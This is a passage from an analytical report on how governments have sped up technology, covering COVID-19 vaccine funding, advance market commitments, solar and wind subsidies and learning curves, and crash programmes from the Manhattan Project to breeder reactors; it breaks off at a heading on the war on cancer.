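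The gains were also uneven. By June 2022, only 13% of people in the poorest countries had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 54% across all low- and middle-income countries.

### Would the vaccines have come anyway?

The eleven months of development relied on decades of earlier research. Researchers tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to stop synthetic mRNA from causing severe inflammation. Canadian scientists developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. Work on another respiratory virus had taught researchers to target a viral protein in the shape it has before the virus fuses with a cell, and in early 2020 they mapped the new virus's spike protein in that shape within weeks.

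The $337 million that the US government spent before the pandemic covers only the research most directly related to the vaccines. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in grants for less closely related research. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. BioNTech and Moderna had already spent years on research and trials for other diseases. A comparison of three companies cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effects of funding and government support, but it casts doubt on whether money alone could have produced a vaccine in 2020.

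Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, and its vaccine still came first. But BioNTech, which designed the vaccine, had German government funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights*. In July 2020 the US government also agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. This was pull funding. Moderna got both pull and push funding, including $1.7 billion for its trials. The two finished a week apart, but Pfizer was a very large company that could pay for its own trials, while Moderna had never brought a product to market.

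Soaring cases in the autumn of 2020 also made the trials quicker, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants catch the disease. Moderna had begun human trials two months before Warp Speed existed, and Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did. Warp Speed therefore probably did little to bring forward the first authorised dose. It may have saved Moderna several months, and it made many more doses available in 2021, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

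### A guaranteed market for pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is a form of pull funding in which donors promise, before companies invest, to top up the price poor countries pay for a vaccine. In return, the companies agree to keep that price low. The largest test of this approach before COVID-19 was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

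Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion that year. Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poor countries, opened the scheme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a share of those doses could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each company to a $225 million bonus on its early sales.

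Kremer and colleagues explain why the designers tied the money to capacity. If donors just add a subsidy to each dose, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and still eventually collect the whole fund. A bigger factory would only bring the money in sooner.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and Gavi was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half of children in eligible countries had received all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues cite one estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives and another that it cost $83 per year of healthy life gained.

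These results show that the vaccine was good value for money, but not how much the commitment contributed. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows when poor countries would otherwise have got the vaccine. As a rough comparison, they used the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without a commitment. In the eligible countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

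Five years is probably an overestimate of the time gained. The WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccine for every country until 2009, three years after its launch, because it was waiting for trials in Africa and Asia. That wait could account for much of the gap.

Activists argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price had to be high enough for companies to take part, and that offering too little could do far more damage than offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though this depends on what donors would have done with the savings. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. Some poorer countries in the Americas, outside the scheme, were paying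 $12 or more.

Another criticism is that the donors chose a nearly finished product. Rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine, and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. The commitment could speed up manufacturing and delivery, but there was little invention left to encourage. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had originally proposed such commitments for diseases that had no vaccine, such as malaria.

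Kremer and colleagues think that targeting a vaccine further from completion might do more good, but that politics favours those closer to it. Companies with a product almost ready lobby harder, and politicians want results while they are still in office. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that a more distant target would also need a different design. Donors mainly need to pay for capacity if the vaccine is finished, but if it does not yet exist, they need to reward the first company to succeed, and saving money for later entrants weakens that reward. Purchase commitments for AI safety tools would involve the same choice between near and distant targets.

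### Human challenge trials

Even in 2020, governments and companies held back from speeding up vaccine testing with human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, a proposal from March 2020, argued that such a trial would need fewer people and less time than an ordinary phase 3 trial, in which most participants are never exposed to the virus. The main objection was that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, added that the social benefit depended on whether a successful trial would lead to faster vaccination, and that supporters needed grounds to expect this.

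In simulations from *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, a challenge trial in favourable conditions prevented about 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths in the United States than the next best design. It had this advantage only if researchers could set it up quickly or the virus was spreading slowly. In most other cases, a challenge trial did worse than an ordinary trial that researchers could adjust or stop as results came in.

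The virus spread quickly, and challenge trials took a long time to set up. British researchers infected their first volunteer in March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* reports that most observers concluded Moderna, Pfizer and AstraZeneca had been right not to use challenge trials.

That judgement benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew in the spring of 2020 that ordinary trials would produce results by November. Challenge trials were also slow to set up partly because sponsors had hesitated. But an earlier result would have helped only if there were doses to give, and companies were still struggling to make enough in January 2021. Preparing challenge trials would be more useful in a slower epidemic, or if manufacturers had already stockpiled doses.

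### The cancelled mRNA projects

On 5 August 2025 the US health department began closing down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the agency that had paid for most of the pandemic work. The department's announcement, HHS (2025), says the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. BARDA let a few late-stage contracts finish but would start no new mRNA projects.

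The Warp Speed trials had found about 95% efficacy for both mRNA vaccines, although protection against infection later faded. Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* calls Kennedy's claim incorrect. New evidence on flu also counts against the claim. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna's potential blockbuster flu* (Pecci, 2026) reports that Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine was 26.6% more effective than the comparison vaccine in a large trial of adults aged 50 and over. The FDA refused to review the vaccine in February 2026 but approved it that August. Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's position.

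Much of the RNA vaccine field has survived. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) found 178 active grants for RNA vaccine research in the NIH's records in late 2025. The grants were worth $1.65 billion, which is far more than a year's spending because some had begun many years earlier. Researchers presented more than 130 studies of mRNA cancer vaccines at a conference in June 2026 (Steenhuysen, 2026, *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts*). In August, a successful cancer vaccine added $45 billion to Moderna's market value in one day (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026, *Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street's faith in Moderna*).

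The government could not undo the discoveries of 2020, and investors will pay for further work that leads to expensive cancer treatments. They have much less reason to pay for the work BARDA cut, on vaccines for a pandemic that may never come. Hull (2026), in *Global Health Watch*, saw signs of resistance to the administration's health and science policies in new funding bills in November. Congress may yet restore the money, but even then the projects will have lost more than a year.

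### Vaccines that money has not delivered

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later no regulator has licensed one, despite the $15 billion of research that Lalani and colleagues mention. The best result in a large trial was about 31% protection, in Thailand in 2009. A follow-up trial in South Africa stopped in 2020 because the vaccine did not work.

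HIV mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. Almost nobody's immune system clears it, so researchers have no natural recovery to imitate. Most people recover from COVID-19, which gave scientists good reason to think in early 2020 that a vaccine was possible. Some of the HIV research helped with the coronavirus vaccines, so the money spent on it was not all wasted.

Good vaccines have been hard to develop for other diseases too. The only licensed tuberculosis vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly, and hepatitis C has none. The first malaria vaccine the WHO recommended, in 2021, took more than thirty years to develop and gives only partial protection. A purchase guarantee for an HIV vaccine would have cost donors nothing so far, because nobody could have claimed it. But it would have given companies little reason to invest while they did not know how to make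 one. Warp Speed's methods would not have helped either, because they shorten the trials and manufacturing that come after scientists have a promising candidate.

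## Subsidising solar and wind power until they became cheap

After American engineers built a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, the main obstacle to solar power was its price, whereas an HIV vaccine still needs a discovery. In its first commercial use, in 1957, solar electricity cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A German household uses one MWh in three or four months. Six decades later, a MWh of solar electricity cost about $20, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Bistline's review of the energy researcher Gregory Nemet's 2019 history of the technology.

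### From satellites to rooftops

The first important customers for solar cells were satellite makers, who had few other ways to get power in orbit. Support then passed from one country to another, according to Nemet's summary on Econbrowser, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. In the 1970s the US government paid for a large research programme and bought panels itself. Japanese electronics companies kept the industry going in the 1980s with small products such as solar calculators. In 1994 Japan began the first big rooftop programme, with a rebate that shrank on a fixed schedule. The cost of an installation fell by more than 65% over the next decade, according to MacroPolo (2021).

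Germany's subsidy law of 2000 quadrupled the solar market, and German engineering companies built machines that automated panel-making. Chinese entrepreneurs, most of whom had trained in Australia, bought these machines and built much larger factories, at first mainly to supply Germany. Foreign investors financed much of this expansion. After 2009 the Chinese government lent the companies billions of dollars, and in 2011 it introduced a subsidy like Germany's. China has been the largest solar market since 2013.

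Nobody planned this sequence. American support shrank in the 1980s and German support after 2012, but each time another country was ready to take over.

Wind power developed in a similar way, led by Denmark. From 1979 the Danish government paid 30% of the cost of an approved turbine, and small companies improved their machines a little with each model. Germany instead built a single giant turbine, Growian, which ran for only about 420 hours in the 1980s before its owners dismantled it.

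### How a feed-in tariff works

Under a feed-in tariff, grid companies must buy all the electricity from a solar panel or wind turbine at a price the government has fixed, usually for 20 years. Germany's 2000 law set the price for solar at about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), when households were paying about 14 cents for electricity. A family whose solar panels produced 4,500 kWh a year therefore received about €2,300. The guaranteed price for new installations fell by 5% each year, but owners kept the price from the year they joined.

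A guaranteed price for solar electricity is pull funding, because owners earn nothing unless their panels produce electricity. California's tax credits for wind farms in the early 1980s rewarded investment rather than output, and some investors bought turbines that soon broke down. A guaranteed price also makes borrowing easy, because a bank can predict the owner's income.

German grid companies recovered the extra cost through a surcharge on electricity bills, from which the government largely exempted heavy industry. The total cost was hard to control because the government had fixed the price and left the quantity open. The price of panels fell faster than the tariff, so owners' profits rose. Germans installed more than 7 gigawatts (GW) a year from 2010 to 2012, about two-thirds of all the solar capacity they had installed by the end of that period. Spain had a similar rush in 2008 and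 later cut payments to existing owners, many of whom sued. Governments have since moved towards auctions, in which the developers who bid the lowest prices win.

### The learning curve in real figures

In the table, installed capacity stands in for cumulative production, and the last column is the learning rate.

| | Start | End | Doublings | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels, 1976 to 2019 | $106 per watt, 0.0003 GW | $0.38 per watt, 579 GW | 20.9 | 24% |
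| Whole solar farms, 2010 to 2025 | 100 (index), 40 GW | 12 (index), 2,393 GW | 5.9 | 30% |

The 2025 capacity and the 88% fall in the cost of building solar farms are International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures, reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). Studies that use the whole series of panel prices up to the early 2000s find a fall of about 20% per doubling. The choice of dates matters a good deal, because four more doublings would reduce the cost to 41% of its present level at a 20% rate, but to 24% at a 30% rate.

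*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives IRENA's latest figures for the levelised cost of electricity, which is the lifetime cost of building, financing and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. New solar farms averaged $44 per MWh in 2025, down 89% since 2010. New onshore wind farms averaged $33, down 71%, and new offshore wind farms $78, down 63%. More than 90% of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant.

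Solar panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories. The solar research programme IEA-PVPS (2026) puts the manufacturers' losses at nearly $5 billion. Prices that cause such losses may not last, so a learning rate calculated from data ending in these years is probably too high.

### Research, larger factories and practice

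Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* by studying what panels cost to make. In 2015 dollars, that cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. They divided it into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on factory size, then worked out how much each technical change had saved.

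The effects of these changes multiply. A more efficient panel, for example, spreads the cost of its silicon, glass and labour over more watts. To avoid counting the same saving twice, Kavlak and colleagues took a kind of average of each cost component over the period and multiplied it by the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old. Panel efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The averaged components add up to about $12.30 per watt, so efficiency saved 12.3 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the $25 fall.

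They then assigned each technical change to a broader cause. For example, they attributed efficiency gains to research and a drop in faulty panels to manufacturing experience.

| Cause | Share of the fall in cost, 1980 to 2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% |
| Larger factories and bulk buying | 22% |
| Practice on the factory floor | 7% |
| Other | 12% |

Kavlak and colleagues credit about 60% of the fall to policies that created a market for solar power. They add the 22%, the 7% and half of the research share, assuming that companies did half of the research and did it because they expected to sell panels. If private research had contributed nothing, the policies' share would be about a third. Either way, this counts all growth in the market as an effect of subsidies, including sales that would have happened without them.

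The shares divide up the total fall in dollars, so they mostly describe the period before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall occurred. The last $3 did more to make solar competitive, since it cut the remaining cost by almost three-quarters. After 2001, typical factories grew from making 13 megawatts of panels a year to making 1,000, and this growth alone explains 36% of the saving in that period, compared with 8% before 2001. The German and Chinese subsidies probably mattered more to the later fall than the overall table suggests.

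### Forecasting from past costs

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used the learning curve to predict costs with a margin of error. Their model is roughly:

log(cost this year / cost last year) = −b × log(experience this year / experience last year) + random error

"Experience" means cumulative production. The method estimates the size of the random error from how erratic a technology's past costs were. Earlier researchers had tested the method by making about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, using only the data available at various past dates. The forecast errors were about as large as the method predicted.

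Standard energy models greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Many of the models had built-in limits on how cheap solar could get or how fast it could spread.

Way and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would cost less than keeping them, even without counting climate damage. They expected the switch to save $5 trillion to $12 trillion, depending on how heavily they discounted future costs.

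Costs since then have roughly followed the curve. IRENA's average for solar fell from $57 per MWh in 2020, or about $70 in 2025 money, to $44, a drop of about 37%. Capacity doubled 1.7 times, which at a 20% learning rate implies a drop of 32%. In 2025 alone, building a solar farm became about 6% cheaper, close to what the curve implies, but higher financing costs cancelled the saving and the levelised cost stayed the same.

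The outlook for installations now looks less promising than the outlook for costs. In the scenario, solar grows for about a decade at somewhat less than its long-run rate of 44% a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) instead expects annual installations to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first drop in over a decade (Øvrebø 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). It expects them to recover only to 632 GW by 2030. Other counts for 2025 range from just over 500 GW to nearly 700 GW. The IEA's forecast of 3.6 terawatts of additions by 2031 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*) amounts to only 1.3 doublings of total capacity, which would make solar about a quarter cheaper at a 20% learning rate.

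### Nordhaus's objection

In 2009 the economist William Nordhaus argued that learning rates confuse the effect of production with progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose costs fall by a rate h each year whatever anyone produces, cumulative production grows at a rate g, and b is the true effect of experience. A researcher who plots cost against production will then find:

apparent b = b + h/g

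The cost of solar power has fallen by about 10% a year, while production has grown by 44% a year. At that pace, production doubles every 1.9 years, and costs fall by 18% in that time. The data would therefore show a learning rate (the fall in cost with each doubling of production) of about 18% even if experience had no effect and the whole improvement came from university research or better machines from the computer chip industry. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry could explain up to 23% of the fall in costs.

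To separate these explanations, researchers need production to change for some reason other than price or time. Lafond and colleagues studied American wartime data that meet this condition, and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience. Applying that share to solar gives a rough estimate of the subsidies' effect. Panel costs fell from $4.08 to $1.08 per watt in the 11 years after 2001. If half of the proportional improvement would have come without any extra production, the same fall would have taken 22 years. The subsidies then brought $1 panels forward by at most 11 years, and by less if some of the market would have grown without them. Experience may affect costs differently in solar factories than in weapons factories, so this estimate could be wrong by several years in either direction.

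The present slowdown may provide better evidence of whether costs fall with time or with production. Way and colleagues note that forecasts based on each have been about equally accurate, because production grew so steadily. If installations now level off, the two forecasts will diverge. A steady fall of 10% a year would make solar 47% cheaper by 2031, while a 20% learning rate and the IEA's forecast of installations imply a fall of 26%.

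### Who paid

The German surcharge, which also supported wind and biomass, peaked at 6.88 cents per kWh in 2017. A household using 3,500 kWh that year paid about €240 in surcharges before tax. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity and seldom own a roof to put panels on, so the scheme moved money from poorer people to richer ones. The government abolished the surcharge in 2022 and has since paid for the subsidies from its budget.

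Law in Action's *How Germany and China Saved the World from Fossil Fuels* says that Germany had paid out more than €200 billion in solar subsidies by 2012. Germany cannot have paid that much by then, because its panels had generated only about 75 terawatt-hours, which even at 50 cents per kWh comes to less than €40 billion. The €200 billion probably includes payments the government had promised panel owners for the rest of their 20-year terms. It also does not subtract the value of the electricity, so the true subsidy was smaller.

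Germans bought most of their solar panels while they were still expensive, and other countries bought most of theirs after prices fell. Many German manufacturers then went bankrupt because they could not match Chinese prices. The IEA expects China to still have over 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity in 2030, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. A country that lost its supply of Chinese panels would keep the ones it already had, which last for decades, so relying on them is less dangerous than relying on imported gas. But the country could no longer add solar power quickly, and China could threaten to cut off supply in a dispute.

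The process was also slow. Solar farms in sunny countries could not compete with new fossil-fuel plants until about four decades after the American programme of the 1970s.

### Why fossil fuels remain

Solar power met three-quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, but coal-fired generation barely changed, according to Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026). Solar supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and most cars, furnaces and boilers do not run on electricity.

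A new solar farm may be cheaper than a new coal plant but still cost more than running an old one, which needs only fuel and upkeep. Solar farms also all produce the most power at midday. In California, South Australia and parts of Europe and China, there is sometimes so much power that prices turn negative and operators switch panels off, according to Gas Outlook (2026). Each additional panel is therefore worth less than the one before. Batteries help, and their cost fell by almost 30% in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues. At good sites, solar farms with enough batteries to be 95% reliable now produce electricity for less than $85 per MWh, but that is nearly twice the cost of solar power alone.

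In 2012 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous published a model that explains why governments might need to tax dirty energy as well as subsidise clean energy. In the model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty machines, and they go where the profit is. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

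(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, and ε measures how easily users can replace one with the other. α is the share of income that goes to machines, which the economists set at one-third. If ε is 3 and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. Scientists therefore keep improving the dirty technology, and its lead grows.

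A research subsidy can reverse this by making clean research pay about two and a half times as much. Once the clean technology is ahead, the same force favours it, and the government can end the subsidy if the two technologies are close enough substitutes. The tax serves a separate purpose, which is to cut pollution from the dirty technology still in use. A tax could also redirect research without a subsidy, but it would have to be much higher and would cost the economy more.

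Solar power only partly fits the model. Most of the money went to buyers, though Kavlak and colleagues' results suggest that a growing market also encouraged private research. Solar panels substitute well for a coal plant at noon but poorly at night, so subsidies may have to last longer, or move to batteries and power lines. Way and colleagues are optimistic about costs, but they also think governments will need policies that discourage fossil fuels.

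### Cutting the subsidies

A US law of July 2025 ended tax credits for wind and solar power ahead of schedule. Projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 could still qualify, while later ones must be running by the end of 2027. The IEA then cut its forecast for American renewable growth to 2030 by almost 50%, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Renewables to Double by 2030 as U.S. Slumps*. This is a change in a forecast, and it also reflects other new restrictions. The law's actual effect is still unclear because developers rushed to start projects before the deadline and can take several years to finish them. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) lists American policy among the causes of this year's worldwide drop in solar additions. But SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expected installations to grow in every region outside China,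 according to pv Europe.

China's cuts had a faster effect. In 2025 its government stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar and wind farms and made them sell at market rates, which were far lower. Øvrebø reports that the research company BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025. Chinese developers had also rushed to finish projects before the rules changed, which explains part of that fall.

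## Crash programmes that succeeded and failed

A crash programme, such as Operation Warp Speed, tries to produce a particular technology within a few years by spending heavily, often on several approaches at once. People who call for new crash programmes usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the moon. But several failed programmes also had large budgets, urgent deadlines and talented staff, so these alone cannot explain the successes.

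### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on an atomic bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The Manhattan Project tested one in July 1945. The project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate was $148 million. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding.

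Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fissile material. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, so the Army built plants for several. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945. Three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, cost $512 million, $478 million and $16 million, and the plutonium works at Hanford cost $390 million. Together they cost about 19 times as much as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

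The parallel routes turned out to be useful. No single plant enriched uranium well enough on its own, so engineers passed it from one to the next. In 1944 physicists found that Hanford's plutonium would explode too early in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned, and they had to invent a much harder design. If that design had failed, they would still have had the uranium bomb.

Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, and several countries were already studying it, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually without the Manhattan Project. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner the project produced one. The Soviet test of 1949 is a poor guide, because Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium design from their spies' reports.

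Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research (Quinn, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, 2014). Work on the bomb continued, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 and was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Some 40 years later, Rotblat described the reasons his colleagues had given for staying. Most often they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms.

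### The wider wartime research effort

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran most of the rest of the American wartime research, including radar and penicillin. It signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion at recent prices, which more than doubled government research spending.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied what happened to the places and fields that received OSRD money. They linked the OSRD's contract records to American and foreign patents, then compared American patenting in the OSRD's main fields with British and French patenting in the same fields. They also compared American counties that had received a lot of money in a field with those that had received little.

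NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) summarises estimates from a working paper on the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By 1970, American patenting in the fields OSRD favoured was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. In the counties it favoured, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level and then rose over a long period. A study that ended in 1950 might therefore have found no lasting effect. In electronics and communications, a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60% to 65% more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s.

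The comparison with Europe probably overstates the effect, because the war damaged Britain and France far more than the United States. The comparison between counties avoids this problem, but the government gave its contracts to places that were already strong, and many of them also received military money during the Cold War. Later growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same fields before the war. Gross and Sampat conclude that companies and researchers gathered where others already were, so an early advantage kept growing. Their results show that a short burst of spending can have effects for decades, but not how much sooner any invention arrived.

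### Synthetic fuels

After oil prices jumped for the second time in the 1970s, the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. The law set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress planned to spend $88 billion, with almost $20 billion available immediately.

The first target was never realistic. Hans Landsberg's *The Death of Synfuels* (Resources for the Future) estimates that a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The target required ten such plants, which would have cost about twice the money available, and nobody had yet built one. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that reaching 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

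Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and most companies pulled out. The largest plant completed was Great Plains in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. Its planned output was equivalent to about 23,000 barrels of oil a day, according to *Synthetic Fuels* (1984), or less than 5% of the 1987 target. The plant needed a separate loan guarantee from the Energy Department to get started. Its owners abandoned it in 1985, leaving the department with the plant and the debt. Congress took back $7.2 billion of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money in 1984, and the corporation closed on 18 April 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*.

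The main problem was that American buyers could get cheaper oil. The chemistry was less of an obstacle. Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War, and South Africa was doing so in the 1980s because other countries restricted its oil supply. Landsberg argued that Congress should have paid for a few plants to learn from instead of setting a production target, and that closing the corporation might prove unwise. But apart from a brief spike in 1990, oil stayed fairly cheap until about 2004, so a large industry built by 1987 would have needed subsidies for most of two decades.

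The losses were smaller than the $88 billion plan suggests. The corporation mostly offered price guarantees, a form of pull funding that cost nothing until a plant produced fuel. One shale plant with a $400 million guarantee had produced almost nothing by early 1986 because of serious technical problems. The loan guarantee for Great Plains exposed taxpayers to a much larger loss, because the government owed the money whether or not anyone wanted the gas.

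### Two attempts to build intelligent machines

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with knowledge instead of only calculating. The project cost ¥54 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and on machines that could carry out many of these steps at once.

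Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built working prototypes, but these fell well short of the original ambitions. In June 1992 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry offered to give the software away. The New York Times reported that the computer industry had moved in another direction and did not want the technology (Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

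Some experts thought this judgement too harsh. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success because it influenced Japanese software research, and said there had been no alternative to logic when the project began. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that it had always been basic research and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that it had spread useful knowledge but doubted that it was a model for later projects. The project also trained many engineers, though this was a modest result compared with the thinking machines its leaders had promised.

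The American reply was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It spent $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993 (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). DARPA planned to develop faster chips, new computer designs and AI software together, then combine them in machines that could see, hear, speak and think. The armed forces would get a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles.

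The computers got much faster, but the AI software did not keep up. It relied largely on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Some worked well on the narrow tasks they were built for, but researchers could not turn them into a general system. DARPA also tried at least eight ways of managing the programme, none of which lasted. By 1991 the official in charge of computer design had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed for its own sake.

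John Alic's review *Computer technology* (2003) argues that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because its aims were varied and kept changing, and because military technology can take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. But Alic notes that federal agencies and defence contractors bought 90% of the computers made by Thinking Machines, the company most closely associated with the programme. The company went bankrupt in 1994. Neural networks, which learn from examples, eventually did much of what both countries had hoped for, but only after about three decades and with far more data and computing power.

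### Breeder reactors

Ordinary reactors mainly use the scarce isotope uranium-235. A breeder reactor turns the rest of the uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it uses. From the 1940s, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India set up breeder programmes because they expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would run short.

*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) reports that Western countries and Japan spent about $50 billion on research into breeders and other reactors between 1974 and 2007. The Soviet Union and Russia spent about $12 billion on breeders alone. No country had a commercially competitive breeder by 2010.

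Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and by 2010 the world had only about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that forecasters in the early 1970s had expected. Breeders were also expensive and unreliable. Water slows neutrons too much for a breeder to work well, so engineers cooled theirs with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. In 17 years, a Russian breeder had 27 sodium leaks, 14 of which caused fires. France's Superphénix cost about $14 billion and produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have made at full power.

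Breeders could save little money because uranium was cheap. At $130 a kilogram, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor. Cochran and colleagues think a breeder would cost at least 25% more to build, which adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if a breeder's own fuel were free, the breeder would be cheaper only if uranium cost more than $560 a kilogram (130 × 1.3/0.3).

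Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of the same study, did not share its pessimism about breeders. Russia has since put a larger breeder into service, while Japan decided in 2016 to scrap its Monju reactor, which had barely run since a sodium fire in 1995.

### The war on cancer

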